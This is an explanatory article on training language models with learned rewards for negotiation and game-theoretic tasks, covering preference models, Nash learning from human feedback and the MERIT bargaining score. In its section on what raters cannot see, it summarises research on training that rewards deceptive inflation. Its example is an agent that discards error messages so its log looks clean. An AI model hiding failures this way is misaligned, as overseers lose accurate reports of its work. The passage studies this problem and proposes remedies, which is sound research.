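# Training language models with learned reward signals for strategic and game-theoretic tasks

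## Strategic tasks and reward signals

In a strategic task, the result of one party's choice depends on the choices of others who have their own aims. Haggling over a used bicycle and playing poker are strategic tasks, but summarising an article is not, because the result does not depend on another party's choices. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, now do both kinds of work, but the usual training methods were developed around tasks like summarising. In the first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then adjust it with a reward signal, a number that rates its output. This number commonly reflects how good a reply looks to a person, or a rating from another model used in place of a person.

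In a negotiation, a reply that looks good can be a poor move, and often nobody can tell until the other side answers. Researchers have therefore tried several sources for the reward, from human raters to programs that solve games. Comparing these sources requires terms from bargaining theory and machine learning.

### One price negotiation

A buyer and a seller are bargaining over a bicycle. The buyer will pay at most 50, the seller will accept no less than 40, and neither knows the other's limit. Economists call these limits reservation prices. They usually depend on each party's alternatives. If another seller offers the same bicycle for 48, the buyer's limit falls to 48.

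The zone of possible agreement is the range of prices from 40 to 50, where both parties are at least as well off as if they walked away. A trade creates a surplus of 50 minus 40, or 10, which the two must divide. At a price of 43, the buyer gains 7 and the seller gains 3, so their surplus shares are 0.7 and 0.3. If the talks fail, both gain zero. This is better than a bad deal, such as one where the buyer agrees to 53 and loses 3. If the seller's limit were 55, no price would suit both, and walking away would be the right result.

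In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) build a bargaining simulator on these definitions. They draw the limits at random, so that a worthwhile deal exists in about 65 per cent of cases. Their formal model assigns a utility of minus infinity to a deal beyond a party's own limit, treating it as a broken instruction rather than just a poor bargain.

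Measuring how well a party bargains takes more than one metric. Surplus share covers only deals at prices both sides can accept, so it ignores failed negotiations. If the seller will take no less than 40 and the buyer will pay no more than 50, a buyer who closes one negotiation in five, always at 41, has an average share of 0.9. That buyer gains only 1.8 per negotiation on average, while one who always settles at 45 gains 5. The deal rate counts every agreement, so a model that accepts any offer gets a perfect score, even when it should have walked away.

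### Equilibrium, exploitability and the price of 45

Suppose, to simplify, that both limits are known and each party writes a price on a slip of paper. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint; otherwise there is no deal. A best response is the strategy that yields the most against the other side's given strategy. If the seller writes 47, the buyer's best response is also 47, because a lower price loses the deal and a higher one raises what the buyer pays. Likewise, if the buyer writes 47, the seller's best response is 47. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

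The same argument works for every price in the zone, not just 47. There is also an equilibrium without a deal. If the buyer writes 35 and the seller writes 55, neither can bring about a trade alone except at a loss. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that when limits are private, no trading scheme can secure every worthwhile trade if it is voluntary, finances itself and gives both sides reason to report honestly. Some failed deals are therefore consistent with competent play.

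The Nash bargaining solution also selects a single price, but in a different way. John Nash listed properties that a reasonable division should have, including that it leaves no gain unclaimed and treats parties in equal positions equally. The only rule that satisfies all of them is to choose the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over no deal. For the bicycle, that product is (50 − p)(p − 40), which peaks at 25 when p = 45 and falls to 21 when p = 47. The rival shop's offer of 48 moves the solution to 44. The even split is a useful benchmark, but a party cannot calculate it without knowing both limits. Ariel Rubinstein later showed that self-interested play can lead to a similar division. In his model, the parties take turns making offers while delay shrinks the surplus, and the division approaches an even split as they become more patient.

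Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against a strategy, compared with equilibrium play. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each player uses each move a third of the time and expects to break even. Against someone who plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, a net gain of 0.25 per round. In the bicycle sale, a seller who accepts anything from 42 upwards lets an informed buyer pay 3 less than in a settlement at 45. This figure depends on taking 45 as the baseline, though, and bargaining has many equilibria. Exploitability is less ambiguous in two-player games where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, such as two-player poker.

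### How preference training works

The standard method for teaching a model what people like is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which established this approach, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and another 31,000 for the final step.

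Preference data consist of paired outputs. Suppose the model is negotiating to buy a bicycle and the seller has asked for 60. In reply A, the model compliments the bicycle and offers 46. In reply B, it mentions cheaper listings and offers 38. A rater picks the better reply, and the dataset includes the choice but usually not the reasons for it.

A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each reply has a score r and that

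P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If r(A) is 1.5 and r(B) is 0.5, raters should choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Only the difference matters, and adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. This is a real contrast with bargaining payoffs, where zero has a fixed meaning: no deal.

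The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and reply. Training lowers −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) across the recorded pairs. With the scores above, that loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so training changes the scores more when the rater prefers the lower-scored reply. After enough pairs, the reward model can score replies that no rater has seen. However, *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a single score per reply can represent only preferences that form one consistent ranking.

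In the last step, policy optimisation, the language model (the "policy", meaning whatever selects the actions) writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The algorithm maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model. A larger β keeps the model closer to the starting model. Developers include this penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and enough optimisation will produce text that scores well without being good. The penalty also preserves bad habits, so if the starting model tends to concede early, it discourages the model from unlearning that. Lambert observes that many developers switch the penalty off when they train reasoning models on answers that a program can check.

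Four algorithms recur in this literature:

- PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) improves the model in small steps, and stops rewarding a change once an output's probability has moved past a set band around its previous value. It also trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect at each point in the text.
- GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) does without that second network. It generates several replies to the same prompt and credits each according to how far its reward lies above or below the group average.
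- DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) skips the separate reward model and learns straight from the pairs, by raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference point.
- KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups with DPO among the direct methods, needs only single replies marked good or bad.

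The choice of algorithm is largely separate from the choice of reward. PPO and GRPO can use any numerical reward, whether it comes from a reward model or a rule, and a developer can build preference pairs for DPO by ranking two negotiations by profit. However, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, reports that carefully tuned PPO can outperform DPO. One likely reason is that DPO in its basic form learns from text written by earlier or different models. In negotiation data, the seller's recorded replies therefore respond to offers that the model being trained did not make.

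A more fundamental mismatch with strategic tasks is that the standard setup treats one prompt and one reply as a complete episode, and the reply has no effect on the next prompt. In the bicycle sale, the offer of 46 affects everything the seller does next. Developers can instead treat a whole conversation as the episode, but then they have to decide how much each message contributed to the final result, a problem known as credit assignment. Negotiations in the simulator of Bergemann and colleagues run for up to ten rounds, and a deal at 43 in the seventh round produces a single number for everything the buyer wrote. Scoring each message separately gives a denser signal, but it requires knowing what a good message is before the outcome is known.

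### Four sources of reward

The table shows how four kinds of reward would treat the same event, a buyer with a limit of 50 who settles at 48.

| Source | Where the number comes from | Reward for settling at 48 | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | Raters choose between dialogues or messages, and training generalises from their choices | Depends on what the raters noticed, which may be tone more than price | Learned |
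| Judge models | A language model scores the text in place of a rater | Depends on the judge's instructions and habits | Learned |
| Computed payoffs | A rule applied to the final result | A gain of 2, or a surplus share of 0.2 | Comparison |
| Game solvers | A program that computes or approximates equilibrium strategies | Depends on how far the buyer's moves fall short of the solver's | Comparison |

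Human preferences provide a learned reward even under DPO, which has no separate reward model, because the trained model's own probabilities encode the reward. A judge model's score also counts as learned, even if nobody trained the judge for bargaining, because its standards come from its own training data. These two sources overlap more than the table suggests. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO-style training now contain preferences supplied by a strong language model, so preference data does not always come from people.

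Computed payoffs, which machine-learning researchers also call verifiable rewards, require no rater, but they do require a clear record of what happened. In free conversation, "around 45" might be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market, so Bergemann and colleagues make their negotiators submit formal offers separately from their messages. Computing payoffs also requires the parties' reservation prices. The designer assigns these in a simulation, but they are private in a real sale. Someone must also decide what to reward, for instance whether closing a deal earns anything beyond the surplus it brings.

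Solvers need even more information: a complete formal description of the players, their possible moves, what each player knows and what each outcome is worth. Such a description exists for poker but not for a chat about a bicycle. Sun and colleagues describe attempts to use language models to translate verbal accounts of a game into a formal language that a solver can process, which may somewhat widen the range of usable games.

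Comparing learned rewards with payoffs and solvers helps identify why training failed. If a model improves at bargaining when trained on payoffs, but not when trained on raters' choices under similar conditions, the problem is probably the reward rather than the model's capacity to learn.

### Competence and agreeableness

Strategic competence means keeping to one's own limits, getting good results against varied opponents, and being hard to exploit. Agreeableness is polite, accommodating behaviour that pleases a reader or counterpart, regardless of the result. Competence can be measured by prices, walk-aways and losses to a determined opponent, and agreeableness by ratings of tone or the counterpart's satisfaction. If two buyers thank the seller equally warmly but one pays 42 and the other 49, both score high on agreeableness, but only the one who pays 42 also scores high on competence.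 Rudeness doesn't guarantee a good result, since a curt buyer may lose the sale.

Researchers do not always distinguish an agreeable manner from poor bargaining. Bergemann and colleagues write that general-purpose models accept losing deals and fail to walk away, and they blame pretraining objectives that reward fluency and agreeableness. Their explanation is reasonable, although preference training seems a more likely source of agreeableness than text prediction. But they score negotiators only on respect for limits, surplus share and deal rate. None of these measures manner, so poor scores on all three would show that a model bargains badly, but not that courtesy was the cause.

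Sellers like buyers who pay more, so a seller's satisfaction rating partly measures how much the buyer conceded on price rather than how agreeable the buyer was. Comparing ratings between deals at the same price would remove much of that effect. Agreeableness can also benefit the buyer in ways that the price of a single sale doesn't reflect, since a seller who feels well treated may close sooner or come back with another bicycle.

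Does training a model on the preferences of raters or judge models make it bargain better, or only make it more pleasant to read? A model buying with a limit of 50 bargains better if it keeps to that limit, pays closer to 40 against sellers it has never met, and resists a seller who has studied its habits. If only its writing has improved, it will still pay 49.

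## What preference comparisons can express about play against an opponent

A model trained on preferences can learn only what the comparisons contain. In a strategic task, a comparison between two messages leaves out some of what makes a move good, even when the rater is careful and knows the game. Theorists have identified several of these gaps and proposed at least a partial remedy for each. Their proofs assume idealised raters and often unlimited data, so the results describe the limits of the method rather than the behaviour of any particular chatbot.

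### The opponent behind the label

When a rater compares two offers in a negotiation, the label depends on the rater's guess about how the other side will respond and on whose gain the rater is judging. For example, a buyer who will pay at most 50 opens with an offer of 42. The buyer gains 8 if the seller accepts and nothing if the seller takes offence and walks away, so the wording of the offer doesn't determine its value. A seller who will take no less than 40 gains only 2 at that price. Suppose the rater marks 42 as better than an offer of 46, which would earn the buyer 4. If every seller accepts 46, the label is right for the buyer only when more than half of sellers also accept 42.

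Raters face the same difficulty in any unfinished game. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of someone comparing two stretches of a chess game. That person will often favour the stretch that captures the opponent's queen, although the only goal is to win. A learner that takes the choice at face value will conclude that queens are worth capturing for their own sake. Marklund and Van Roy compare three ways of reading such choices:

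- Under partial return, the rater adds up the rewards within the stretch and ignores what comes next.
- Under cumulative advantage, the rater judges how close each action came to the best one available. This reading recovers the rater's goal only if the rater understands the game correctly.
- Under bootstrapped return, the rater adds the rewards so far to a forecast of what will follow, and the forecast may be wrong.

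The third reading gives a stretch of play the score Σ r(s, a) + V(s_T), where r is the reward for each action a in situation s, and V is the rater's forecast from the last situation, s_T. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if r and V together reproduce the rater's choices, r captures the right goal even when the forecast is mistaken. The proof relies on two axioms: a reward function can represent the rater's preferences over complete futures, and the rater ranks unfinished play using a single consistent picture of how it would continue. Labels pooled from several raters can violate the second axiom, because one rater may picture a patient seller and another an easily offended one.

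In the bicycle sale, r is zero until the parties agree on a price. Comparisons between opening offers therefore reveal only V, the raters' beliefs about sellers, so a developer who wants to learn r must include some completed deals. Even a correct r specifies only what the buyer wants, not which sellers the model will meet.

A rater who compares finished negotiations does not have to guess how the seller will respond, but the comparisons can still favour the less profitable offer. Suppose a buyer values an item at 50, and 60 per cent of sellers accept 42 while the rest walk away, but all of them accept 44. Offering 42 earns 4.8 on average and offering 44 earns 6. A rater who compares outcomes by profit will still prefer 42 in 60 per cent of pairs, because it earns 8 when accepted. A Bradley-Terry reward model then scores 42 higher by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and training moves the buyer towards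 an offer that earns 1.2 less on average. The comparisons record that 8 is better than 6 and 6 is better than 0, but not the size of either gap.

*Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that no learning algorithm can get around this in general. The learner chooses an action each round and sees only noisy rankings of the actions' payoffs. One construction uses two environments, and action *b* always yields 0 in both. In the first, action *a* yields −0.5 with probability 4/13 and 0.15 otherwise, for an average of −0.05. In the second, *a* yields −0.02 about 58 per cent of the time and 0.1 otherwise, for an average of about 0.03. Action *b* is therefore better in the first environment and *a* in the second, but *a* ranks first about 57 per cent of the time in both. Because the learner cannot tell the environments apart, it will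 lose a fixed amount per round in at least one of them, however long it plays.

Liu and colleagues also find conditions under which rankings are enough. One is that payoffs change slowly from round to round, as they do when the other players adjust their strategies in small steps. If everyone uses the proposed algorithms, average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Another is that the rater sees every action, ranks by average results so far, and is somewhat noisy. The noise helps because a rater who always ranks the better action first gives the same ranking whether that action is better by a little or a lot. A model that faces a new, unrelated seller in each conversation does not meet the first condition, so it would need raters who keep track of results across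 many sales.

### Randomised play and the 70/30 policy

In some games, a predictable player loses, so the right strategy is to randomise. The simplest example is matching pennies, in which the model and its opponent each show heads or tails. The model wins 1 from its opponent if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players show heads with probability 1/2.

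Against an opponent who plays this equilibrium, heads and tails are each worth exactly 0 to the model. Raters who judge the two actions by their results will prefer each one half the time, so the learned reward difference r(heads) − r(tails) is zero. With a KL penalty of weight β and a starting policy π_ref, the best policy has a standard form:

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β).

When the rewards are equal, the exponential factor is the same for both actions and cancels, so the best policy is π_ref itself. If the model showed heads 70 per cent of the time before training, it still does so afterwards, whatever the value of β. An opponent who notices can show tails every round, win 70 per cent of rounds and lose the rest, for an average gain of 0.4 a round. Dropping the penalty does not help, because with equal rewards 50/50 scores no higher than any other policy.

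The labels in this example are accurate, but they fail because a fixed reward for each action cannot represent the fact that heads becomes a worse choice as the model shows it more often. One remedy is to collect labels against the current policies. Against the 70/30 model, the opponent's tails is worth 0.4 and its heads −0.4, so training moves the opponent towards tails. Fresh labels for the model then favour tails as well. Once the model switches to tails, the opponent loses by showing tails, but a reward model trained on the opponent's earlier labels would keep rewarding that action. The developer therefore has to renew the labels as the policies change.

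If both players train on fresh labels with the same β, and the opponent starts from 50/50, the equilibrium is no longer 70/30. With β = 1, the model shows heads about 61 per cent of the time and an opponent can gain 0.21 a round. With β = 0.1, it shows heads 50.2 per cent of the time and the possible gain falls to 0.004. Simple updates may circle the equilibrium without settling on it, so the choice of algorithm matters.

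Asking raters again after every update is expensive, so it would help if one large dataset were enough. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examine what such a dataset must contain in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their setting, each player has a separate label showing which of two recorded games went better for that player. They prove that records of equilibrium play alone are not enough to find an equilibrium. Suppose that in every record of the bicycle sale where both parties write a price on a slip, both write 45. The records do not show what the buyer would have got by writing 43, or the seller by writing 47, so they cannot establish that 45 is a stable choice for either.

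It is enough for the data to cover unilateral deviations, meaning every way one player can depart from the equilibrium while the others keep to it. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues in simulated environments, including the cooking game Overcooked, are consistent with this, since adding trivial play to expert demonstrations considerably improved the trained agents. However, the algorithm behind the proof is too slow to run, and the practical version relies on a method designed for cooperative games, so the experiments provide little evidence about bargaining.

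The coverage result suggests that transcripts of expert negotiators may not be enough to learn from, because they would contain few of the deviations a learner needs to see, such as a buyer accepting too early or bluffing badly. A developer also has to know roughly where the equilibrium lies before collecting deviations from it. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends this work to datasets with some corrupted records. It also estimates each agent's reward separately, and its basic result requires data that cover both the rewards and how one situation leads to the next.

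### Strategies that beat each other in a cycle

Suppose strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 80 per cent of games. This is the cycle in rock-paper-scissors, except that no win is certain. If the dataset has equally many games for each pairing, each strategy wins half its games overall. The best Bradley-Terry fit matches each strategy's predicted number of wins to its recorded number, which here requires equal scores. The fitted model therefore predicts 50 per cent for every pairing, and a policy trained on it gets no signal that A is a poor choice against C.

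Uneven data can make the model's predictions even less accurate. If the dataset has games between A and B and between B and C, but none between A and C, the fit scores A above B by ln 4, or 1.39, and B above C by the same amount. It therefore predicts that A beats C 94 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 20 per cent. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) attributes the error to giving each response a single score, which forces the three strategies into one ranking.

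One solution is to give each response several numbers. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests a general preference model that does this and compares two responses with a formula whose sign flips when their order is swapped. Two numbers per response are enough for the example. If A, B and C sit at equal distances around a circle and the comparison depends on the sine of the angle from one to the other, each beats the next. The model captured cycles in a dataset built to contain them, so the format works, but this test doesn't show how often the format is needed for ordinary preference data.

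A model of who beats whom still leaves open what to play. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, answer this by turning the comparisons into a game. Two players each choose a policy for writing responses, and a player's payoff is the probability that a rater prefers its response to the other's. The aim is a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest rival:

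π* = argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

With the three strategies above, always playing A scores only 20 per cent against C, its worst opponent. Playing each strategy a third of the time scores 50 per cent against any opponent, and no policy can guarantee more. A single score per strategy could not produce this randomised solution.

Munos and colleagues argue that cycles can arise even if every rater is consistent. In their example, one group of raters prefers response 2 to response 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and a third prefers 3 to 2, with each group otherwise indifferent. If the first group makes up 30.3 per cent of raters and the others split the rest equally, response 1 gets the highest Bradley-Terry score by a small margin. A policy that maximises the score therefore always produces response 1, although raters choose response 2 over it 65 per cent of the time. The Nash policy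 produces responses 1 and 2 about 35 per cent of the time each and response 3 about 30 per cent.

The algorithm they propose, Nash-MD, repeats a short procedure. It first forms a blend m of the current policy and the starting model by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to a weight. It then sets the new policy by

π_new(y) ∝ m(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ m)),

where η is the step size. This resembles the formula that left the 70/30 policy unchanged, except that the term in the exponent is now a comparison with a blend that changes at every step. The preference model takes both responses as input, so it can supply these new comparisons without going back to human raters, at least for responses similar to those it has seen. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy approaches the equilibrium of the KL-penalised game, with a distance that shrinks in proportion to one over the number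 of steps. Many older methods guarantee this only for the average of all past policies, and storing those would take a great deal of memory for a large language model.

The proof covers policies small enough to write out as a table of probabilities. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), which proves convergence for a related algorithm, notes that drawing exact samples from such blends is difficult in practice. In a text-summarisation experiment, Munos and colleagues used another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. One version of Nash-MD won about 60 per cent of comparisons with a model trained in the usual way on a reward model, while plain self-play won 49 per cent. They warn that a fair comparison is difficult, and they did not tune the methods carefully, so the experiment mainly shows that the approach can run on a real language model.

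*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a related algorithm that rewards each output by the share of other current outputs it beats. If the policy plays B half the time and A and C a quarter each, A earns 0.575, B 0.5 and C 0.425. Training shifts the policy towards A because B is common. As A becomes more common, the reward for C rises. In tests on simulated continuous control tasks, the method learned more efficiently than training on a reward model.

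In Nash learning from human feedback, the players are two candidate responses to the same prompt. The bicycle seller is not a player, and despite its name the method does not train a model to play games. Suppose the only options are a courteous offer of 46 and a blunt offer of 42, and 80 per cent of raters prefer the courteous one. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium is to offer 46 every time, even to sellers who would have accepted 42. Raters are unlikely to prefer another policy to this one, but sellers may find it easy to exploit. The survey by Sun and colleagues lists this method among algorithms for training on general preferences and covers language models as game players separately.

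The two games coincide only in a symmetric contest with a winner and a loser, when "A is preferred to B" means that A beat B when they played each other. Their data requirements also differ. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) gives an error bound for the response game that does not depend on the alternative with the worst coverage in the data. This is a looser condition than coverage of every unilateral deviation.

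### What the rater cannot see

In a real negotiation, raters may see only the transcript, whereas the raters discussed so far knew what happened, or at least what was at stake. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse raters who see part of the record and fill in the rest with beliefs. These raters' choices between two episodes follow the same sigmoid curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, but depend on the results they expect given what they saw. Standard training treats these choices as if the raters had seen everything, so with enough data it finds the policy that looks best to them.

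The main theorem assumes that what the rater sees follows from what happened without any randomness, and that training reaches the optimum with unlimited comparisons. Take one policy that is truly best but does not look best, and another that looks best but is not. Compared with the first policy, the second must show at least one of two faults:

- Deceptive inflation: it looks better to the rater, and the rater overestimates its results by more on average.
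- Overjustification: the rater underestimates its results by less on average, but the actual results are worse.

Both can occur in the bicycle sale if the rater does not know the buyer's limit. Suppose the limit is 50, but the rater thinks 50 and 60 are equally likely. The seller will take no less than 53. A deal at 53 loses the buyer 3, but the rater expects an average gain of 2 and so prefers the deal to walking away. A model trained on this rater's choices will sign the deal. This counts as deceptive inflation even without any intent to mislead, because the definition depends only on the rater's estimates and how good the policy looks.

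To illustrate overjustification, suppose the buyer's limit is 50, but a different rater thinks it is equally likely to be 40 or 50. A buyer who stays quiet and settles at 45 gains 5, but the rater estimates a gain of 0. If the buyer announces the limit and pays 49, the rater can see a gain of 1. Training therefore favours giving away the model's most valuable private information to satisfy the rater, even though this costs the buyer 4.

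Lang and colleagues give two examples in which an agent installs software and the rater reads the log. In the first, the agent can run a command that discards error messages. If the rater is not suspicious enough of an empty log, training favours hiding failures. In the second, the agent can print long reports that the rater dislikes, and a rater who distrusts an empty log ends up rewarding them. Simulations of the first example switched between behaviours exactly where the theory predicted, and simulations of the second matched the theory in all but four settings. The analysis also covers DPO, since it learns from the same choices.

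The proposed remedy is to model what the rater saw and believed. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters whose beliefs they knew. It produced the best policy in three of four cases where standard training had failed, although they attribute one of the three to luck. Small errors in the assumed beliefs do little damage if the correct beliefs would have identified the results uniquely, but often they would not. If a rater always considers two hidden cases equally likely, raising the value of one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves every choice unchanged, so no amount of data can distinguish the original values from the altered ones. Simulated bargaining allows a simpler solution. The developer assigns the limits and can therefore show them to the rater along with the final price. Studies of foresight and hindsight feedback test this option directly.

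### Comparing whole negotiations

Comparing complete negotiations reduces several of these difficulties. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) recommends this for conversations in general because only the full exchange shows whether the speaker reached the goal. Its method runs two conversations from the same starting point, obtains a judgment of which went better, and then looks for an equilibrium, as Nash learning from human feedback does. In the bicycle example, the rater no longer has to guess whether the seller will accept 42, and an early concession counts against the buyer if it leads to a worse price six rounds later. But the label still depends on which sellers took part, and the rater still needs to know the limits. The comparison also doesn't show how much better one deal was than the other.

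Learning is slower when one label covers many decisions. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) show that when the data contain only a noisy total reward for each episode of H steps, the shortfall from the best policy scales as H²/√n, where n is the number of episodes. Coming within ε of the best policy therefore takes on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do better in general. When the data include a reward for every step, the known rate is on the order of H³/ε². For a ten-round negotiation, the extra factor of H means roughly ten times as many episodes, ignoring constants. Pairwise preferences have the same leading rate as noisy totals.

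The calculation assumes that every step can earn up to one point, so the possible total rises with the length of the episode. The bicycle sale has only 10 units of surplus to divide, however long the talks last, so relying on a single label may be less of a disadvantage than the calculation suggests. Ren and Xie also consider a harder case in which an episode succeeds only if every step does. In that case, the number of episodes needed can grow as 2^H, which is about a thousand for ten rounds. A tense negotiation is closer to this case, because one insulting message can end the talks and the final result does not show which message did it.

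*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) gives a more favourable bound for learning from preferences, including with DPO. Earlier results mostly required the data to cover whole episodes like those of the best policy, while this one requires coverage only of individual situations and actions. In a board game, the new requirement is much easier to meet than the old one because many sequences of moves lead to the same position. In a conversation, the situation includes everything both parties have said, so two negotiations seldom pass through the same one unless the developer reduces them to something like the latest pair of offers. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that a fundamental separation between feedback on outcomes and feedback on each step remains even when new episodes are gathered during training.

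Zhang and colleagues encountered the credit assignment problem when they trained a reward model on comparisons of whole games and had it predict a reward for each step. The predictions were sparse and spiky, and standard algorithms struggled to learn from them. Penalising large differences between the predicted rewards of neighbouring steps helped. Such smoothing suits tasks in which progress is gradual, but progress in bargaining is often less even, which is one reason some training methods score individual messages. A buyer can lose most of the surplus in the single message that reveals the limit of 50, and a smoothed reward would attribute part of that loss to the harmless messages before and after it.

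## Studies of what human raters can specify and judge

A person who compares two negotiations can judge which result the buyer should want, such as a low price or the right bicycle, and whether a particular message, such as an opening offer of 42, makes that result more likely. People may be good at the first judgment and poor at the second. Ordinary preference data mix the two, because the rater records only a single choice. A survey of bargaining dialogues provides evidence mainly about how well people judge which results to want, and experiments on shopping advice provide evidence about how well they judge what leads to those results.

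### A score fitted to raters' choices

In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), Oh, Aghazada and colleagues asked crowdworkers which of two negotiations went better for the buyer and turned the answers into a formula. The dialogues came from AgoraBench, a simulator in which two language models haggle over one of nine products, from a cup to a drone. The seller always opens above the buyer's limit, so the buyer has to negotiate. Different settings allow deception, give the seller a monopoly or a bad reputation, permit payment by instalments, or offer cheaper substitutes. The survey used dialogues in which both sides could deceive and the seller stocked four versions of the product.

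The researchers recruited 180 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 20 for each product, and showed each person 20 pairs of dialogues. In the first ten pairs, the buyer got the item it wanted in both dialogues. In the other ten, the two dialogues ended with different items. The raters said which negotiation was more favourable to the buyer, which was closer to a real purchase, and which used the better strategy.

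The resulting score, MERIT, adds three terms:

- Consumer surplus, CS = (limit − price) / (limit − cost). This is the surplus share from the bicycle example, with the seller's cost as the seller's limit.
- Negotiation power, NP = (asking price − price) / (asking price − cost). This measures how far the buyer brought the seller down from the first asking price.
- Acquisition ratio, AR, the similarity between the item bought and the item wanted. A separate model converts each item's description into a list of numbers, and AR is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It equals 1 when the buyer gets the wanted item.

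Oh and colleagues fitted the weights with a Bradley-Terry model, in which

P(first dialogue preferred) = sigmoid(α·dCS + β·dNP + γ·dAR),

where d marks the difference between the two dialogues. After rescaling to add up to 3, the weights were 1.01 for consumer surplus, 0.88 for negotiation power and 1.10 for the acquisition ratio. The rescaling preserves the ranking of dialogues but discards information about how consistently people chose. Multiplying all the weights by 10, for example, would leave the ranking unchanged but turn mild preferences into near certainties.

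*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives the prices for a worked example. The buyer wants a DSLR camera and has a limit of $500. The seller asks for $550, and the camera's cost is $400. A digital camera is also available, with an asking price of $430 and a cost of $300.

| Result | CS | NP | AR | MERIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
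| DSLR at $450 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| DSLR at $500 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Digital camera at $400 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 1.57 |
| No deal | – | – | – | 0 |

The first two rows match a pair of dialogues from the survey, and the score favours the cheaper purchase. The earlier version reports the same weights to four decimal places but mentions only twenty participants in total. It therefore appears to describe the same survey, so its agreement with the later version is not a replication.

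### What the fit can and cannot separate

The fitted score predicted raters' choices with an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for a measure based only on profit. The AUC is the probability that the score favours the first dialogue more strongly in a pair where the rater chose the first than in a pair where the rater chose the second. A score unrelated to the choices would have an AUC of 0.5.

Oh and colleagues fitted the weights to the merged choices for all products and describe no held-out data, so 0.80 appears to measure fit to the same choices used to set the weights. Overfitting is probably small, since there are only three weights and possibly thousands of choices. However, the test does not measure how well the score would predict choices about a tenth product or about dialogues written by people.

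The rater filter could also raise the AUC. The researchers kept only people who gave an expected answer to the first question in at least seven of the first ten pairs. They don't report how many people passed, and someone answering at random would pass about 17 per cent of the time. When both dialogues end with the same item, the expected answer was probably the cheaper deal. If so, the filter removed people who disagreed with a price-based score, which would inflate both AUC values on those pairs.

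The separate weights for consumer surplus (CS) and negotiation power (NP) are less meaningful than their decimal places make them look. For a given product, the limit, asking price and cost are fixed, so both terms fall linearly as the price rises. Cutting the price of the DSLR by $50 always raises CS by 0.50 and NP by 0.33, which adds 0.80 to the score under the fitted weights. Weights of 1.60 for CS and 0 for NP would add the same amount, as would 0 for CS and 2.40 for NP, so no comparison between two purchases of this camera can distinguish these sets of weights.

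Pooling the products only slightly helps to separate the effects of NP and CS. Across the nine wanted items, a price cut changes NP by 0.67 to 0.88 times as much as it changes CS. The two terms differ more when the buyer chooses a substitute. The digital camera's asking price, for example, is already below the buyer's limit. But AR also changes in these comparisons, and the researchers give no margins of error for the weights. The weights of 1.01 for CS and 0.88 for NP are therefore poor evidence that people care slightly more about the buyer's surplus than about beating down the seller's price.

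The same argument helps explain why MERIT outperformed profit. When both dialogues end with the same item, MERIT and profit always give a higher score to the dialogue with the lower price. The improvement must therefore come largely from comparisons between different items, where profit does not measure whether the buyer got the camera it wanted. Some of it may come from putting cups and drones on a common scale before pooling them. It is plausible that raters care which item the buyer gets, and this finding depends much less on the exact weights.

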